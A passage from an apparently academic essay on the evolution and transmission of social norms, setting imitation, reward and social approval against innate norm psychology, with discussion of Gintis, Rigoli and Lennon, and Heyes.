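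Other research suggests that norms often serve whoever can impose them. In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) propose that a society's rules largely reflect how well different parties can enforce what they want. In *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets (2021) predicts from a model that a group's long-term behaviour depends mostly on a balance between material payoffs and the values an outside authority promotes. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* simulates people who can internalise a norm of cooperation, and who first produce a resource together and then fight over it in pairs. They began as equals and ended up in a cooperative but hierarchical society.

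Evidence that a norm benefits a group therefore isn't evidence that it benefits everyone who has learned to value it. The people at the bottom may still have been better off with internalised norms than without them, because a small share of a large harvest can be worth more than all of a tiny one.

Copied ends can also spread when they benefit nobody. Gintis accepts that once people can internalise norms, nothing prevents them from taking on harmful ones, such as dangerous displays of physical strength, as long as the harm isn't too great. He thinks the damage is limited because people tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and because groups with better norms grow faster.

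The first of these works only if people can see who is doing better. Smokers enjoyed cigarettes, and often the admiration of their friends, for decades before they became ill. The effects of how people prepare manioc also take a long time to appear. When people can't see the consequences, stubborn attachment to tradition can preserve a harmful practice as easily as a useful one. Competition between groups could eventually eliminate the harmful practices, though probably too late to help the people who copied them.

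### Does imitation keep old values alive?

Rigoli and Lennon suggest that reward and imitation have complementary roles. When conditions change, different things start to bring food, safety and respect, and people who experience this begin to value those things. But most of their neighbours still hold the old values, and people who learn by imitation tend to copy the majority. Rigoli and Lennon think this copying is useful because it stops a group from abandoning values that have worked well until it has good evidence against them. It may also keep the group together during the change.

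Rigoli and Lennon offer the start of the Industrial Revolution in England as a possible example. A few employers in the textile industry had profited from new machines and came to value innovation and efficiency. Many more kept to the traditions and regulations of the town guilds. Rigoli and Lennon speculate that the innovators had learned from reward and the traditional employers from one another.

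The second group may also have had money at stake. An employer who couldn't afford the new machines had good reason to defend the old rules, whatever he valued for its own sake. The same problem affects the example of the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population and left the surviving peasants better able to bargain with their landlords. Some historians cite the peasants' frequent revolts as evidence that they then came to want freedom. But they may have wanted it all along and only then had a chance of getting it.

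The theory is more helpful with rituals and taboos that no longer have an obvious function. People may have first valued them because they brought some reward, and later generations may simply have copied the value. This is more plausible for customs that are little burden to follow. But communities often enforce their taboos, so reward could be preserving these values too.

Imitation preserves old values when people copy the majority, but it can also speed up change. The boy at the skate park copied one impressive 17-year-old and took up something nobody in his family did. Byrnes's account of why 13-year-olds look to slightly older teenagers suggests that this is common. The effect of imitation therefore depends on whom people copy, and Rigoli and Lennon themselves think medieval serfs were less likely to copy the rich than poor people are today.

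### Is a special adaptation necessary?

Many researchers think natural selection has given people psychological mechanisms specifically for social norms. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, traces this view to Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who suggested in 2006 that children are born with a system for picking up the rules around them. In their account, children learn what the rules are, but they don't have to learn the wish to follow them as ends or to punish anyone who breaks them.

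Heyes thinks general abilities may be enough. On her account, people rely partly on learning processes that they share with many other species and use for many other purposes. They also rely on ways of thinking about rules, which children build up as they talk and deal with other people. She calls such ways of thinking "cognitive gadgets" and argues that each generation passes them on through culture, much as it passes on reading, which nobody thinks has its own genes. She presents this as a theory still to be tested against the older one.

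The usual evidence for an innate mechanism doesn't clearly favour it over learning. Every known society has norms, but a universal practice can be learned, as cooking is. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game differently from an adult, but by that age adults have corrected them many times. Six-year-olds will give something up to punish an unfair division between two other people. In experiments with money, adults will also give some up to punish unfair strangers they will never meet again. This may show an innate wish to uphold norms, or it may show habits from ordinary life, where a reputation for fairness is usually useful.

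Approval could explain much of what others attribute to a special mechanism. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory of cultural evolution, argued that natural selection favours learning from others when it takes less effort and risk than learning alone. They counted reinforcement as a demanding and risky form of learning alone. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* replies that reinforcement takes little effort or risk when the reward or punishment comes from other people. A scolding teaches a child not to eat a poisonous mushroom at much less risk than a bite would. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can frown at a bad technique while the farmer is using it.

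This works only if the people who approve and disapprove at least partly want what is good for the learner. A father has little reason to teach his son to farm badly, but a rival might have one. The paper suggests that people's interests in early human groups were close enough for this to work. It draws on work by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks our ancestors were already cooperating 1.8 million years ago. When a whole group hunts together, for example, everyone can see who takes more than a fair share and has a reason to object.

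If this account is right, natural selection could have produced people who share many of their neighbours' ends without giving them a special mechanism for copying those ends. They would only need to learn from reward and care what others think. The gene in Gintis's model could equally represent this kind of ability or a special mechanism, because the model doesn't specify how people internalise a norm. On this account, a mother's disapproval of shortcuts would be enough to make even Henrich's manioc cook value the full preparation for its own sake.

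A special mechanism would be easier to defend if children took on other people's ends with very little experience of praise or correction. Parents praise, correct and explain more in some societies than in others, so researchers could compare the age at which children in each society begin to follow norms when alone. If the age hardly varied, that would count against Heyes. If children who received less feedback started much later, general learning would seem the better explanation, although researchers would still have to find out whether the children had picked up approval and disapproval in less obvious ways.
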